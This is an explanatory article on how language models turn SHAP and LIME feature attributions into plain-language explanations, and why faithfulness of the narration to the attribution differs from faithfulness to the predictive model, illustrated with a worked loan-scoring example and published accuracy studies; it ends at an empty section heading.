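# Two layers of faithfulness when a language model narrates a feature attribution

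## From a prediction to a paragraph: how narrated attributions are made

A narrated feature attribution is a short text in which a language model explains another model's prediction. The other model might score loan applicants, value houses or flag students at risk of failing a course. It turns the facts of a case into a number, usually in a way that is too complicated for a person to follow. Explainable AI methods divide this number among the inputs, and the language model then puts the shares into words.

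Attributions are put into words for the people who receive them. SHAP, the most widely used of these methods, produces a table of signed numbers, and Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) point out in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* that a loan applicant can hardly make sense of a SHAP value such as +0.135. They also note that Article 86 of the EU AI Act provides for a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of decisions in fields such as credit scoring. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to put the numbers into words in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, and *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) reviews later work of the same kind on tabular, image and graph data.

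Making a narrated attribution takes three steps. First, a predictive model, such as a credit-scoring model, makes a prediction about a case. Then a separate program computes the attribution, a list of signed numbers representing how much each feature (input) contributed to the prediction. Finally, a language model, the narrator, receives the attribution with some background information and writes the narration. Errors can enter at the second step, if the attribution misdescribes the predictive model, and at the third, if the narration misreports the attribution.

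### The loan applicant and the SHAP values

A hypothetical lender uses a predictive model to give every applicant a credit score. The average score is 500, and one applicant scores 485. The attribution divides the 15-point shortfall among three features: income gets −10, missed payments get −9 and years at the current address get +4.

These contributions add up to −15, which is exactly the gap between 485 and 500. The property is additivity. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call it local accuracy and write it as

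$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

where $f(x)$ is the prediction for the input $x$, $M$ is the number of features, $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$, and $\phi_0$ is the average prediction. For the applicant, 485 = 500 − 10 − 9 + 4.

Additivity fixes only the total. Contributions of −1, −18 and +4 would also add up to −15, and they would make for a very different explanation. SHAP settles the individual shares with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together:

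$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the full set of features, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out feature $i$, and $|S|$ is the size of the group. The term $v(S)$ is the applicant's expected score when only the features in $S$ are known, so the square bracket is the change in expected score when feature $i$ joins the group. The fraction in front is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. A SHAP value is therefore the average change in expected score when a feature becomes known, taken over all the orders in which the features can be revealed one at a time.

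With three features there are eight groups, and one can do the sum by hand. Suppose the lender's model yields these expected scores:

| Features known | Expected score |
|---|---|
| none | 500 |
| income | 487 |
| missed payments | 488 |
| years at address | 504 |
| income, missed payments | 481 |
| income, years at address | 491 |
| missed payments, years at address | 492 |
| all three | 485 |

Income lowers the expected score by 13 points if it becomes known before missed payments (500 to 487, or 504 to 491) and by 7 points if it becomes known after them (488 to 481, or 492 to 485). Each case occurs in three of the six possible orders, so income's attribution is the average, −10. Missed payments lower the score by 12 points if they become known before income and by 6 if after, which averages to −9. Years at address add 4 points in every order.

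The two bad signs overlap in this model, since together they take off 19 points, while their separate effects would add up to 25. A simpler model that always took off 10 points for this income and 9 for these missed payments, and added 4 for the address, would get the same attribution. A reader can't tell from the three numbers which model the lender uses.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given $v$, the Shapley formula gives the only additive contributions with three properties: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets a contribution of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same, whatever the other features are, its contribution does not fall. In practice, defining $v$ requires some decisions. Most predictive models cannot run with a feature missing, so the program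 commonly fills the gap with values from other cases and averages the resulting predictions. Somebody has to choose these other cases, which form the baseline.

Real models also have more than three features. Twenty features form over a million groups, so software estimates the values from a sample of groups or, for models made of decision trees, uses a faster algorithm called TreeSHAP. For a linear model with independent features, the formula simplifies to $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, the model's weight for the feature times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. This shows that a contribution is always a comparison. If the lender's model were linear and gave income a positive weight, a contribution of −10 from income would mean that the applicant's income is far enough below average to lower the prediction by 10 points.

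### LIME's local fit

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, arrives at a similar-looking list by another route. The program makes many altered copies of the input and runs the predictive model on each of them. It gives every copy a weight according to how close it is to the original. Then it fits a simple model, usually a linear one with few terms, to the predictive model's outputs, and the coefficients of that simple model become the attribution. In symbols, LIME looks for

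$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the predictive model, $g$ is a candidate from the set $G$ of simple models, $z$ is an altered copy of the input, and $z'$ is a simplified record of which parts of the original the copy retains. The squared difference measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ on that copy. The weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ from the original grows, at a rate that the width $\sigma$ sets. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalises complexity; in the original experiments it simply caps the number of features that may appear.

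Ribeiro and colleagues aim for what they call local fidelity, which means the simple model should behave like the predictive model near this one input, even if it fails elsewhere. A LIME weight for income is the slope of a line near the applicant, whereas a SHAP value for income is a share of the distance between the applicant's score and the average. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression returns exactly the Shapley values under one particular choice of weights and penalty. With LIME's own settings it does not, and local accuracy, consistency or both can fail, so the LIME weights for the loan need not add up to −15.

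### What the narrator receives

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that uses GPT-4o as its narrator. The program computes SHAP values, keeps the features with the largest contributions in either direction, and writes each one as a triple of name, value and contribution. For a house-price model, one triple is "Living area square feet, 2090.00, 16382.07". The prompt explains this format and adds a line of context saying that the model predicts house prices, which supplies the unit. GPT-4o typically writes, in effect, that the 2,090 square feet of living space raise the predicted price by about $16,400.

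A user of Explingo sets the style by writing three to five sample narrations, which the narrator imitates. Generating and grading a text cost about 0.38 cents. MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language* reports that the more style guidelines the group added, the more likely the language model was to introduce errors. Comparative words such as "larger" caused particular trouble. Explingo did not give the narrator average values, so nothing in the prompt supported the comparison, and the second language model, which does the grading, could mark such a text as inaccurate.

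Other prompts are fuller. Martens and colleagues gave GPT-4 a table with the value and the SHAP value of every feature, told it whether the prediction had turned out to be correct, and asked for a "plausible, fluent story" of at most eight sentences about the most important features. Van den Bulck and colleagues supply five blocks of information:

- a description of the data, including which protected attributes (such as sex or age) the predictive model did not use
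- an explanation of what a SHAP value is
- the applicant's feature values, next to averages or distributions among accepted applicants, with the predicted probability and the decision threshold
- the three features with the largest SHAP values
- the writing task

The last block limits the text to 250 words, calls for advice on what the applicant should do next, and forbids the narrator to print the SHAP values. So the reader learns the order and direction of the reasons but not their size.

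In all these systems, SHAP calculates the attributions and the language model puts them into words. A developer could instead give a language model the applicant's details and the score and ask it why the score is low. Zytek and colleagues decided against this because such direct explanations risk inaccuracy and hallucination (invented content). As the table of expected scores above illustrates, a program has to run the predictive model on many altered inputs to find out what income contributes. A language model that only reads the application hasn't done this, so it can only offer reasons that tend to matter for loans in general.

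Martens and colleagues illustrate the difference with an image classifier that mistook a lighthouse for a missile. Blurring the cloud in the picture changed the classifier's answer. When GPT-4 was given this information, it wrote that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. Without it, GPT-4 attributed the mistake to the lighthouse's elongated shape, a sensible guess that missed what the test had found. Survey respondents found the uninformed stories only somewhat less convincing. Across six such images, 66.8% rated them at least as convincing as an explanation they had written themselves, compared with 75.4% for the informed ones.

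Using SHAP to compute the attributions removes one way the language model could make things up, but it doesn't correct any flaws in the SHAP values, which are given to the model as fact.

### Descriptions and narratives

The simplest text about the loan would read, "Income contributed −10 points, missed payments −9 and years at address +4." Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, call this a description, a static list of features without context. They contrast it with a narrative, a connected account that relates the features to one another and explains why the model made the prediction.

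Their own example shows what a description can leave unclear. It gives the credit amount's contribution as +0.13 for an applicant whom the model rates a good credit risk. The description doesn't mention that a plus sign counts towards bad risk in that attribution, so a lay reader may well take +0.13 for good news. The narrative version states that the amount pushes the decision towards bad risk and that the applicant's age, 22, pushes it back towards good risk.

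For the loan applicant, a fluent narration could run as follows:

> Your score is 485, a little below the average of 500. The main reason is your income, which lowered your score by 10 points. Missed payments were the second reason and lowered it by another 9. Your years at your current address raised it by 4 points.

Every number here comes from the attribution, as do the order and direction of the reasons. A narrator told to explain more might add that a modest income leaves little room for an unexpected bill. Many readers would find this explanation plausible, but it isn't in the attribution, which gives only the figure of −10.

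Cedro and Martens have a rule that narratives should give explicit cause-effect mechanisms, and one of their measures counts phrases such as "as a result" and "due to". But attributions give little support for such phrases. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stress that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a reference distribution, which become causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. When a narration explains how low income leads to default, the mechanism usually comes from the narrator's general knowledge.

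Van den Bulck and colleagues print in full a loan denial narrative by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that mixes information from the prompt with the model's own assumptions. The narrative compares the requested 48 months with an average of around 18 among approved applicants, and identifies the length of the loan as the strongest factor. Both statements come from the prompt. The narrative also states that a low checking balance "signals limited financial cushion" and raised concerns about repayment, but the SHAP values contain no information about cushions or concerns. The text still received full marks on the researchers' automatic checks of rank, direction and feature values. *How good is my story?* (2024) points out that nobody can check assumptions of this kind against the SHAP table, because the table has no entry for them.

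Developers disagree about whether to welcome the additions. Zytek and colleagues list them as future work under the name of rationalization. For a house that sells for more because it dates from 1930, the narration could add that older houses in that market have better materials and a unique history. This could help a buyer, or a researcher trying to understand a surprising pattern, if it is true of both the market and the model. Five of the data scientists whom Martens and colleagues surveyed were wary, and one described a narration as "postulating beyond the facts".

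### Convincing and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's prediction was correct.

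A faithful explanation can also sound absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME gave high weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no bearing on either subject. But "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. LIME's strange explanation was useful because it showed that the classifier was relying on an accident of the data. A narrator instructed to write a plausible story would have had to either disregard that instruction or leave out the finding.

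Jacovi and Goldberg singled out text generators that learn from human-written explanations as a case in which plausibility dominates, since nothing ties their output to the model being explained. This is less of a problem for a narrator that works from SHAP values, because the attribution constrains what it can properly say. But their warning about the consequences of unfaithful explanations still applies. They imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may then be the worst case.

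They also argue that human judgement should play no part in a test of faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would need no explanation of it. Lay readers found the SHAP-based stories of Martens and colleagues convincing in 93.2% of cases, but by this reasoning the figure measures plausibility, not faithfulness. In one of the paper's sample stories, a loan applicant lives in "their own house", while the table of facts above it lists the housing as rent. A reader can catch that error by checking the table, but neither the table nor the story shows whether the SHAP values behind the story describe the credit model correctly.

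## Two relations, and why one does not guarantee the other

The predictive model, the attribution and the narration form three pairs, each with its own measure of fidelity. Narration fidelity is how well the narration matches the attribution the narrator received. Attribution fidelity is how well the attribution matches the predictive model's behaviour. End-to-end fidelity is how well the narration matches the predictive model's behaviour, regardless of the attribution.

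An evaluator can test narration fidelity by comparing the text with the SHAP table, without running the predictive model. Testing attribution fidelity requires running the model on altered inputs to see whether its outputs change as the SHAP values imply. Testing end-to-end fidelity also requires running the model, but it checks the sentences the applicant reads rather than the table.

An applicant who asks why the score is 485 wants an explanation with end-to-end fidelity. But Van den Bulck and colleagues report that narration fidelity is the most common evaluation criterion in work on narratives. Researchers use "faithfulness" for both, so readers may not be able to tell from a high faithfulness score whether the text is true of the model.

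### Four routes to one sentence

The lender's model adds 4 points for the applicant's years at the current address, regardless of the order in which the features become known. Suppose the attribution software has a fault and returns −6 for income, −5 for missed payments and −4 for years at address. These numbers still add up to −15, so an additivity check does not detect the fault. The narrator may copy the sign for years at address or reverse it, whether the table it receives is correct or faulty.

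| Attribution for years at address | What the applicant reads | Narration matches attribution | Attribution matches model | Sentence is true of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | "raised your score" | yes | yes | yes |
| +4 | "lowered your score" | no | yes | no |
| −4 | "lowered your score" | yes | no | no |
| −4 | "raised your score" | no | no | yes |

A sentence can be true when both steps are sound or when both are faulty, and it can be false because of a fault at either step. The applicant sees only the sentence, so they can't tell which steps, if any, were faulty.

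If both layers are faithful, any claim in the narration that the attribution contains is true of the model. Other claims remain untested, even when both layers score perfectly. For example, no number in the attribution corresponds to the remark that a modest income leaves little room for an unexpected bill.

An unfaithful narration of a faithful attribution is the easiest failure to catch, because readers can check the narration against the table. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, found one in a credit-risk system they had built. The system averages SHAP and LIME scores and passes the four strongest factors, with their signs, to a small language model with 2.7 billion parameters. In the case they audited, the language model described three factors as raising the risk of default, although the attribution scored all three as lowering it.

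The audit shows only that the text contradicts the attribution. It doesn't show how the predictive model itself treated the three factors, which the attribution may misrepresent. Pratama and Tseng call an attribution "evidence about a model, not a transcript of it" and warn that anything built on it inherits its noise.

When the attribution is unfaithful but the narration is faithful to it, the applicant is misinformed even though the narrator does what the developer asked. An automatic comparison of the text with the table gives this narration a perfect score. A more accurate narrator doesn't help, since it will report the −4 even more reliably.

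In the remaining case, both layers fail and the errors can cancel. The software returns −4, the narrator writes that the years at the address raised the score, and the applicant reads a true statement. Two sign errors always cancel, because there are only two signs and reversing the wrong one gives the right one. Ranking errors may not cancel, because a ranking can be wrong in more than one way. If the faulty attribution puts missed payments first and the narrator then moves years at address to the top, income is still in the wrong place.

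An experiment by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues in *How good is my story?* suggests that narrators produce cancellation more often than chance would. They took tables of the four features with the largest SHAP values, reversed every sign and the order of importance, and had four language models from 2024 write narratives in the usual way. If the narrators had made errors at the same rate as on unaltered tables, about 4% of the original signs would have reappeared. Between 15% and 31% did, depending on the narrator.

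The altered tables contained nonsense, such as that scoring five goals makes a team less likely to win a man-of-the-match award. On student data, narrators most often restored the sign for the number of classes a student had failed before. The researchers hypothesize that a language model departs from an unreasonable table to tell a story that sounds plausible. Their test is extreme, because a faulty attribution in practice is unlikely to reverse every sign. Some of the counted restorations may also be sentences too ambiguous to give a clear direction. Still, the test is good evidence that a narrator's errors depend on the table's contents.

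This tendency helps only if the predictive model matches common sense. If the lender's model really did take off points for a long stay at one address, a narrator with the same habit would turn a correct −4 into a false "raised your score". Van den Bulck and colleagues observed this kind of error, which they call a plausible falsehood, in data on employees in Saudi Arabia. According to the SHAP values, having one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o-mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. This kind of narrator is least reliable about a model's surprising features, which are often what a reader most needs to hear about.

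### How the error rates combine

Suppose that a set of narrations gives the direction of 100 contributions. The narrator reports 98 of the attribution's signs correctly, and 70 of the attribution's signs match the behaviour of the predictive model. Multiplying 98% by 70% gives 68.6%, but this calculation omits directions that are true of the model because of cancelling errors, where the attribution has the wrong sign and the narrator reverses it.

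The narration gives 68 true directions if the narrator's two mistakes both reverse correct signs, and 72 if they both reverse wrong ones. If the narrator's mistakes are independent of the attribution's, they reverse 1.4 correct signs and 0.6 wrong ones on average, so the expected number of true directions is 70 − 1.4 + 0.6 = 69.2.

For the general formula, let $a$ be the share of signs that the narration reports correctly, $b$ the share of the attribution's signs that match the model, and $x$ the share for which both hold. The share for which neither holds is then $1 - a - b + x$. A direction is true of the model if both steps are right or both are wrong, so the end-to-end accuracy $E$ is

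$$E = x + (1 - a - b + x) = 1 - a - b + 2x$$

Under independence $x = ab$, and $E = ab + (1-a)(1-b) = 0.686 + 0.006 = 0.692$.

Without independence, $x$ can still not be larger than the smaller of $a$ and $b$. Nor can it be smaller than $a + b - 1$, because two shares that add up to more than the whole must overlap by at least the excess. Putting these two limits into the formula gives

$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; E \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|$$

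which is 68% to 72% in the example. (If $a + b$ is less than 1, the overlap can shrink to zero and the lower bound becomes $1 - a - b$.)

The distance between the bounds is $2(1 - \max(a,b))$, or twice the error rate of the more accurate layer. If the narrator is right 98% of the time, the bounds are therefore at most 4 percentage points apart, and dependence has little effect on the result. Dependence matters much more when the narrator is weak. GPT-4o-mini stated 71.2% of the directions correctly across the four datasets of Van den Bulck and colleagues. Combined with the same 70%, this yields 58.5% under independence, but the bounds are 41.2% and 98.8%, so we can infer very little about the text from the two separate accuracies.

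The formula also shows that improving an already good narrator can add little. A perfect narrator would bring the example to exactly 70%, which is at most two points better than before, and two points worse if the old mistakes happened to be repairs. The other 30 points can only come from a better attribution.

To combine two accuracies in this way, an evaluator has to measure both on the same signs. Van den Bulck and colleagues score the three features with the largest SHAP values and leave out any for which the text gives no direction. If a test of the attribution covered all twenty features of a credit model, it would measure accuracy on a different set of signs, and the bounds would not apply.

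The 98% is realistic, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 98.6% in the same study. The 70% is an illustration, and measuring the real value would first require an agreed test of the true sign. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies how language models explain their own answers, offers a principle for such a test. An explanation counts as faithful if reading it helps people better predict what the model will do with similar inputs. For example, someone who reads that the applicant's years at the address raised the score should expect a lower score if the same applicant had lived there for an average length of time. An evaluator can check this prediction by running the lender's model on the altered application.

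This works well for the loan applicant, because years at address add 4 points in every order. But another feature might add 5 points if it becomes known before income and subtract 3 if it becomes known after. Its SHAP value is the average, +1. An evaluator who holds the applicant's other features fixed and averages over other values of this one finds that the applicant's own value lowers the score by 3 points. Both numbers describe the model correctly, even though their signs differ. Whether the attribution's plus sign is an error depends on which question the evaluator meant the explanation to answer.

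### A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction

None of the three relations depends on whether the prediction is correct. The lender's model might underrate people with irregular incomes because its training data come from a recession, and the applicant might in fact be able to repay. Income would still have lowered the score by 10 points, so the explanation would be faithful even though the prediction was wrong.

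The two failures need different fixes. A lender who discovers that the model underrates such applicants should retrain it or overrule the score. Changing the narration would only hide the problem, because the faithful account of the income effect lets people notice it. In other cases, the score is well founded but the narration gives false reasons for it, and retraining the model would not correct the narration.

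*DISSOLVR* (2026) contains an extreme case. Its system predicts how well chemical compounds dissolve and has a language model explain the predictions. To check the language model, the researchers had it explain a trained predictor and an untrained one with random settings. The prompt template stayed the same, but the SHAP values and other evidence in it changed with the predictor. Over 30 pairs, the explanations agreed very little.

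The researchers conclude that the narrator follows the evidence it receives and doesn't fall back on general chemistry. Low agreement supports the claim that the text depends on the evidence, but it doesn't show that the text reports the evidence correctly. A narrator that misreported both tables would also produce two different explanations. If the narrator did report correctly, it wrote faithful explanations of a model that had learned no chemistry. SHAP needs only a model's outputs, so it works just as well on a useless model.

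Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, measured the two sources of error separately. They trained a two-billion-parameter language model to give an estimate and an explanation for each student, starting with simulated data because they knew the true effects only there. One version was trained on the true effects and another on the output of an ordinary statistical estimator. The version trained on the true effects ranked the important variables perfectly and cited no irrelevant ones. In the version trained on the estimator's output, almost all the remaining error came from the estimator, and the language model reproduced it in equally fluent prose.

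The quality of the prose was independent of the quality of the estimates, which means good writing is no evidence of a sound source. The result concerns estimates that are wrong about the world, so it doesn't show how often an attribution misdescribes a model. When the team moved on to survey data on American high-school students, 98.8% of the explanations passed a check against the numbers they were supposed to describe. The true effects in that data are unknown, and such a check can't establish whether the numbers were right.

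An explanation can also look more faithful than it is when the predictive model is right about the world. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) scored explanations of models for diabetes, credit and criminal reoffending by whether a reader could use them to predict which way the model's output would move after a change to the input. Guessing gives 0.5. A language model that had no explanation tools and wrote from general knowledge scored 0.74, higher than any system that used tools.

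The likely reason is that the predictive models had learned common knowledge, such as that people with earlier offences are more likely to reoffend. Kim and colleagues then removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the models. On the reoffending data, the score of the language model without tools fell from 0.78 to 0.54, close to guessing. They treat this only as a diagnostic, because retraining also changes a model in other ways, and the figures are rough, with twelve questions per dataset. Still, a high score on a familiar task may mean only that the explanation and the model both reflect common knowledge.

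### The assumption of a faithful table

Researchers who evaluate narrations usually take the attribution as given, and some say so. *How good is my story?* measures faithfulness to the SHAP table and extends the result to the predictive model by assuming that the table "is itself fully faithful". It also acknowledges published criticism of SHAP. Yifan He and David Martens make the same assumption in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, where a program checks each narrative and a language model revises it. Once the program finds no more errors, it reports that the narrative is "100% faithful to the SHAP table". Van den Bulck and colleagues call the attribution a ground truth and set aside possible flaws in both the attribution and the predictive model.

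When an applicant complains about a false sentence, the lender needs separate tests to find out which part to repair. If the table has +4 and the text has "lowered", the error is in the narration. If the table has −4, the lender should check the software that produced the table.

Keeping the narrator separate from the attribution also makes it easier to replace. Van den Bulck and colleagues gave five narrators the same SHAP values from the same predictive models, and the share of correct directions ranged from 71.2% to 98.6%. A lender could switch to a more accurate narrator without changing the credit model or recomputing the attributions. Checking a narration against the attribution table requires only the text and the table, so researchers can check thousands of narrations while the debate about SHAP continues.

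Van den Bulck and colleagues also argue that a fair model with a fair attribution can still get an unfair narration, because the feature values that lead to narration errors are more common in some groups than in others. In the Saudi data, 53% of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men, and GPT-4o-mini got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of the women and 70% of the men. An audit of only the predictive model and its SHAP values would miss this disparity.

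The division works less well if the layers affect each other. On unaltered tables, the narrators in *How good is my story?* got at least 96% of the signs right. On the reversed tables, they matched the signs they were given only about 69% to 85% of the time. A lender who measured a narrator's accuracy on sound attributions and applied it to faulty ones would overestimate how closely the text follows the table. The bounds in the sign arithmetic hold only if accuracy is measured on the tables the narrator will receive.

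The applicant who gets the letter isn't told about the assumption either. Researchers know precisely what "faithful to the SHAP table" means, but the applicant has never seen the table and wants to know about the lender's decision. Kim and colleagues object that existing systems treat the output of explanation tools as reliable and just put it into words. They tested this in a computer game by deriving predictions from each explanation and running the game-playing model to see whether the predictions came true. A system that used SHAP and other tools without checking its draft scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency but 0.17 for faithfulness to the model.

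The 0.17 is the share of those predictions that came true, which is a harder standard than the share of true sentences. A game is also a more complicated setting than a loan application. Because the figure covers the whole chain, the wrong predictions could come from the tools, from what the language model added when it wrote the explanation, or from mistakes it made when the researchers used it again to turn explanations into predictions. Finding out which requires testing each part separately.

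## Does the narration match the attribution?

To check a narration against its attribution, an evaluator has to turn the text back into a table. A person can do this for one letter, but a lender that sends thousands needs a program. Zytek and colleagues have a language model grade the whole text at once. David Martens's group at the University of Antwerp, which produced most of the available measurements, uses the language model only to list the claims in the text, then compares them with the SHAP table using ordinary code.

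### Turning the text back into a table

In *How good is my story?*, GPT-4o extracts the claims. Its prompt contains the narration and a list of features with descriptions, but no SHAP values, so it can't copy the right answers. For each feature in the text it returns three items: the feature's rank in importance, the sign of its influence, and the feature's value if the text gives a number. The code then computes an accuracy for each kind of item:

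$$A = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{j \in K}\delta(x_j,\, x_j^{*})$$

Here $x_j$ is the item extracted for feature $j$, $x_j^{*}$ is the correct entry from the narrator's prompt, and $\delta$ equals 1 if they are the same and 0 if not. $K$ is the set of features for which the text contains that item. The results are the rank, sign and value accuracies.

The loan narration from the first section gives this result:

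| Feature | Rank in text / table | Direction in text / table | Applicant's value in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| income | 1 / 1 | lowered / −10 | not stated |
| missed payments | 2 / 2 | lowered / −9 | not stated |
| years at address | 3 / 3 | raised / +4 | not stated |

All three ranks and all three signs match, so both accuracies are 100%. Suppose instead that the narrator had put missed payments ahead of income and written that the years at the address lowered the score. Sign accuracy would be 67%, because two of the three signs would be right. Rank accuracy would fall to 33%, because a single swap puts two features in the wrong place. This is one reason rank scores are usually lower than sign scores.

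"Value" means the applicant's own data, such as the number of missed payments, not the contribution of −9. The loan narration includes no such data, so $K$ is empty and the value accuracy is undefined. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* uses a variant of the formula that counts an unstated value as correct, so the same text would score 100%. If a text about four features states two values and gets one wrong, the original formula gives 50% and the variant 75%. Value accuracies from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

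None of the three accuracies measures the size of a contribution, so a letter could state that income took off 30 points instead of 10 and still get perfect scores. The original formula doesn't penalise omissions either, so a letter that mentioned only income would score one out of one. Van den Bulck and colleagues counted omissions separately and found that 94% to almost 100% of the three most important features appeared in the text, depending on the narrator.

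The scores also depend on the extractor. To test GPT-4o in this role, the 2024 researchers shuffled the SHAP values among the features before narration and compared the resulting 60 texts with the original tables. The check found errors in all 60. They then ran it on 60 narrations they had written themselves, and it flagged eight. Seven of these contained a real mistake or an unclear statement, and one was a false alarm.

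The test with shuffled tables is fairly easy, because a shuffle moves at least two features and finding one error is enough to flag the text. It is weaker evidence of how often an extractor misses a single reversed sign. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked individual items by hand. They used Grok 4.20 as the extractor because language models tend to favour text from their own family, and its provider had made none of their narrators. Of the 100 narrations they checked, 94 had no errors and six had one each. With about ten items per narration, the error rate is below 1%, which could explain a gap of half a point between two narrators but not a gap of 20 points.

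### What narrators score

The 2024 test covered 60 predictions, 20 each from data on football matches, German loan applicants and school students. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large each narrated all 60 in four separate runs. The signs in their narrations matched the table in 96.2% to 99.6% of cases, and the feature values matched in 96% to 100%. Rank accuracy was between 90% and 98% for GPT-4o and between 82% and 91% for the other three. The researchers' own narrations got about 97% of the signs, 93% to 95% of the values and 94% to 97% of the ranks right. So the four models copied signs and values about as reliably as people who knew the method, but all except GPT-4o made more mistakes with the order.

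The instructions made a large difference to sign accuracy. It was 96% to 99% with a long prompt that told the narrator to make each feature's rank and direction clear, and 77% to 92% with a short prompt that contained the same data without this advice. Not every error means the narration contains a false statement, because the extractor has to guess when a text never makes clear whether a feature helped or hurt.

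Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model careful instructions. Their prompt contained the four strongest factors with their signs, the applicant's data, and short lists of the features that matter most or are most sensitive. They asked for two or three sentences without numbers and set the model to choose the most probable next word at every step. The text still reversed three of the four factors. Pratama and Tseng point out that all these controls act on the input and that nothing in such a system inspects the text it produces, so they conclude that developers have to check the text after generation.

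Yifan He and David Martens built such a check in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, published in March 2026. Their loop works as follows:

1. A language model extracts ranks, signs and values from a narration.
2. Code compares them with the SHAP table and reports each mismatch, for example that the feature "savings" has an error in its value.
3. The narrator receives this feedback with its original instructions, including the table, and revises the text.
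4. The cycle repeats until the code finds no mismatch or the rounds run out.

The experiment by He and Martens began with 100 narrations by an older DeepSeek model about five datasets, including diabetes and stroke. They used the worst of four runs to leave room for improvement. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled every role in the loop, the number of texts with errors fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. Sign accuracy rose from 95.8% to 100%. Llama 3.3 70B still had 23 flagged texts after two revisions, but this fell to 12 when the feedback also gave the correct rank, sign or value.

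More rounds of revision helped little. After nine, 27 of the 500 texts from the five language models were still flagged. He and Martens read them and found that 23 were false alarms by the extractor, usually caused by vague wording. In one narration about a football team, possession "slightly" improved the team's chances and its shots gave a "minor" boost, and extractors ranked the two differently. He and Martens didn't look for errors that the extractor had missed, so the remaining error rate could be higher than it appears.

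A loop that also rewards good prose loses much of this gain. He and Martens added a style critic, a language model that assessed only how well the text flowed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 28 texts had errors after two revisions, compared with 9 in the same system without the critic. Most of the added errors were in the ranks. For instance, the critic's feedback would favour grouping all the favourable factors together, which reads better but breaks the order of importance. The feedback could also include reversing a feature's stated influence to fit common sense.

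Van den Bulck and colleagues tested single drafts without a loop later in 2026. Each of five narrators explained 400 unfavourable decisions from four datasets, and the scores varied widely:

| Narrator | Values correct | Signs correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large (2512) | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
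| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

More expensive models generally narrate more accurately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs twenty times as much per word of input as GPT-4o-mini. A lender that runs a small model on its own computers, perhaps to protect applicants' data, may get less accurate narrations.

The newer Mistral model has lower sign accuracy than its predecessor had in 2024, but it isn't necessarily worse. The 2024 sample was balanced between the two outcomes, whereas every text in 2026 had to explain a refusal or a similar setback. Features that counted in the person's favour are awkward to fit into such a text, and they account for most of the sign errors.

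### A perfect score on a wrong table

All these accuracies take the table in the prompt as correct, so a narrator that copies a wrong table exactly still gets 100%.

The faulty loan software from the previous section returned −6 for income, −5 for missed payments and −4 for years at address, where the correct values are −10, −9 and +4. The order of importance is the same in both tables, so the rank accuracy doesn't change. The sign accuracy depends on which table the evaluator uses:

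| Direction given for years at address | Scored against the correct table | Scored against the faulty table |
|---|---|---|
| "raised your score" | 3 of 3 signs | 2 of 3 signs |
| "lowered your score" | 2 of 3 signs | 3 of 3 signs |

The lender has only the faulty table, so its check finds no errors in the false letter and an error in the true one. If the lender used a correction loop, a narrator that happened to write "raised" would receive feedback that years at address has a sign error. It would change the word to "lowered", and the program would then find no errors.

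The researchers could detect the shuffled tables in the 2024 test only because they had kept the originals. An evaluator with only the shuffled table would have given the highest marks to the narrator that copied the table's errors most exactly. A more careful extractor or a longer correction loop wouldn't help, because neither runs the predictive model.

### The narrator's expectations

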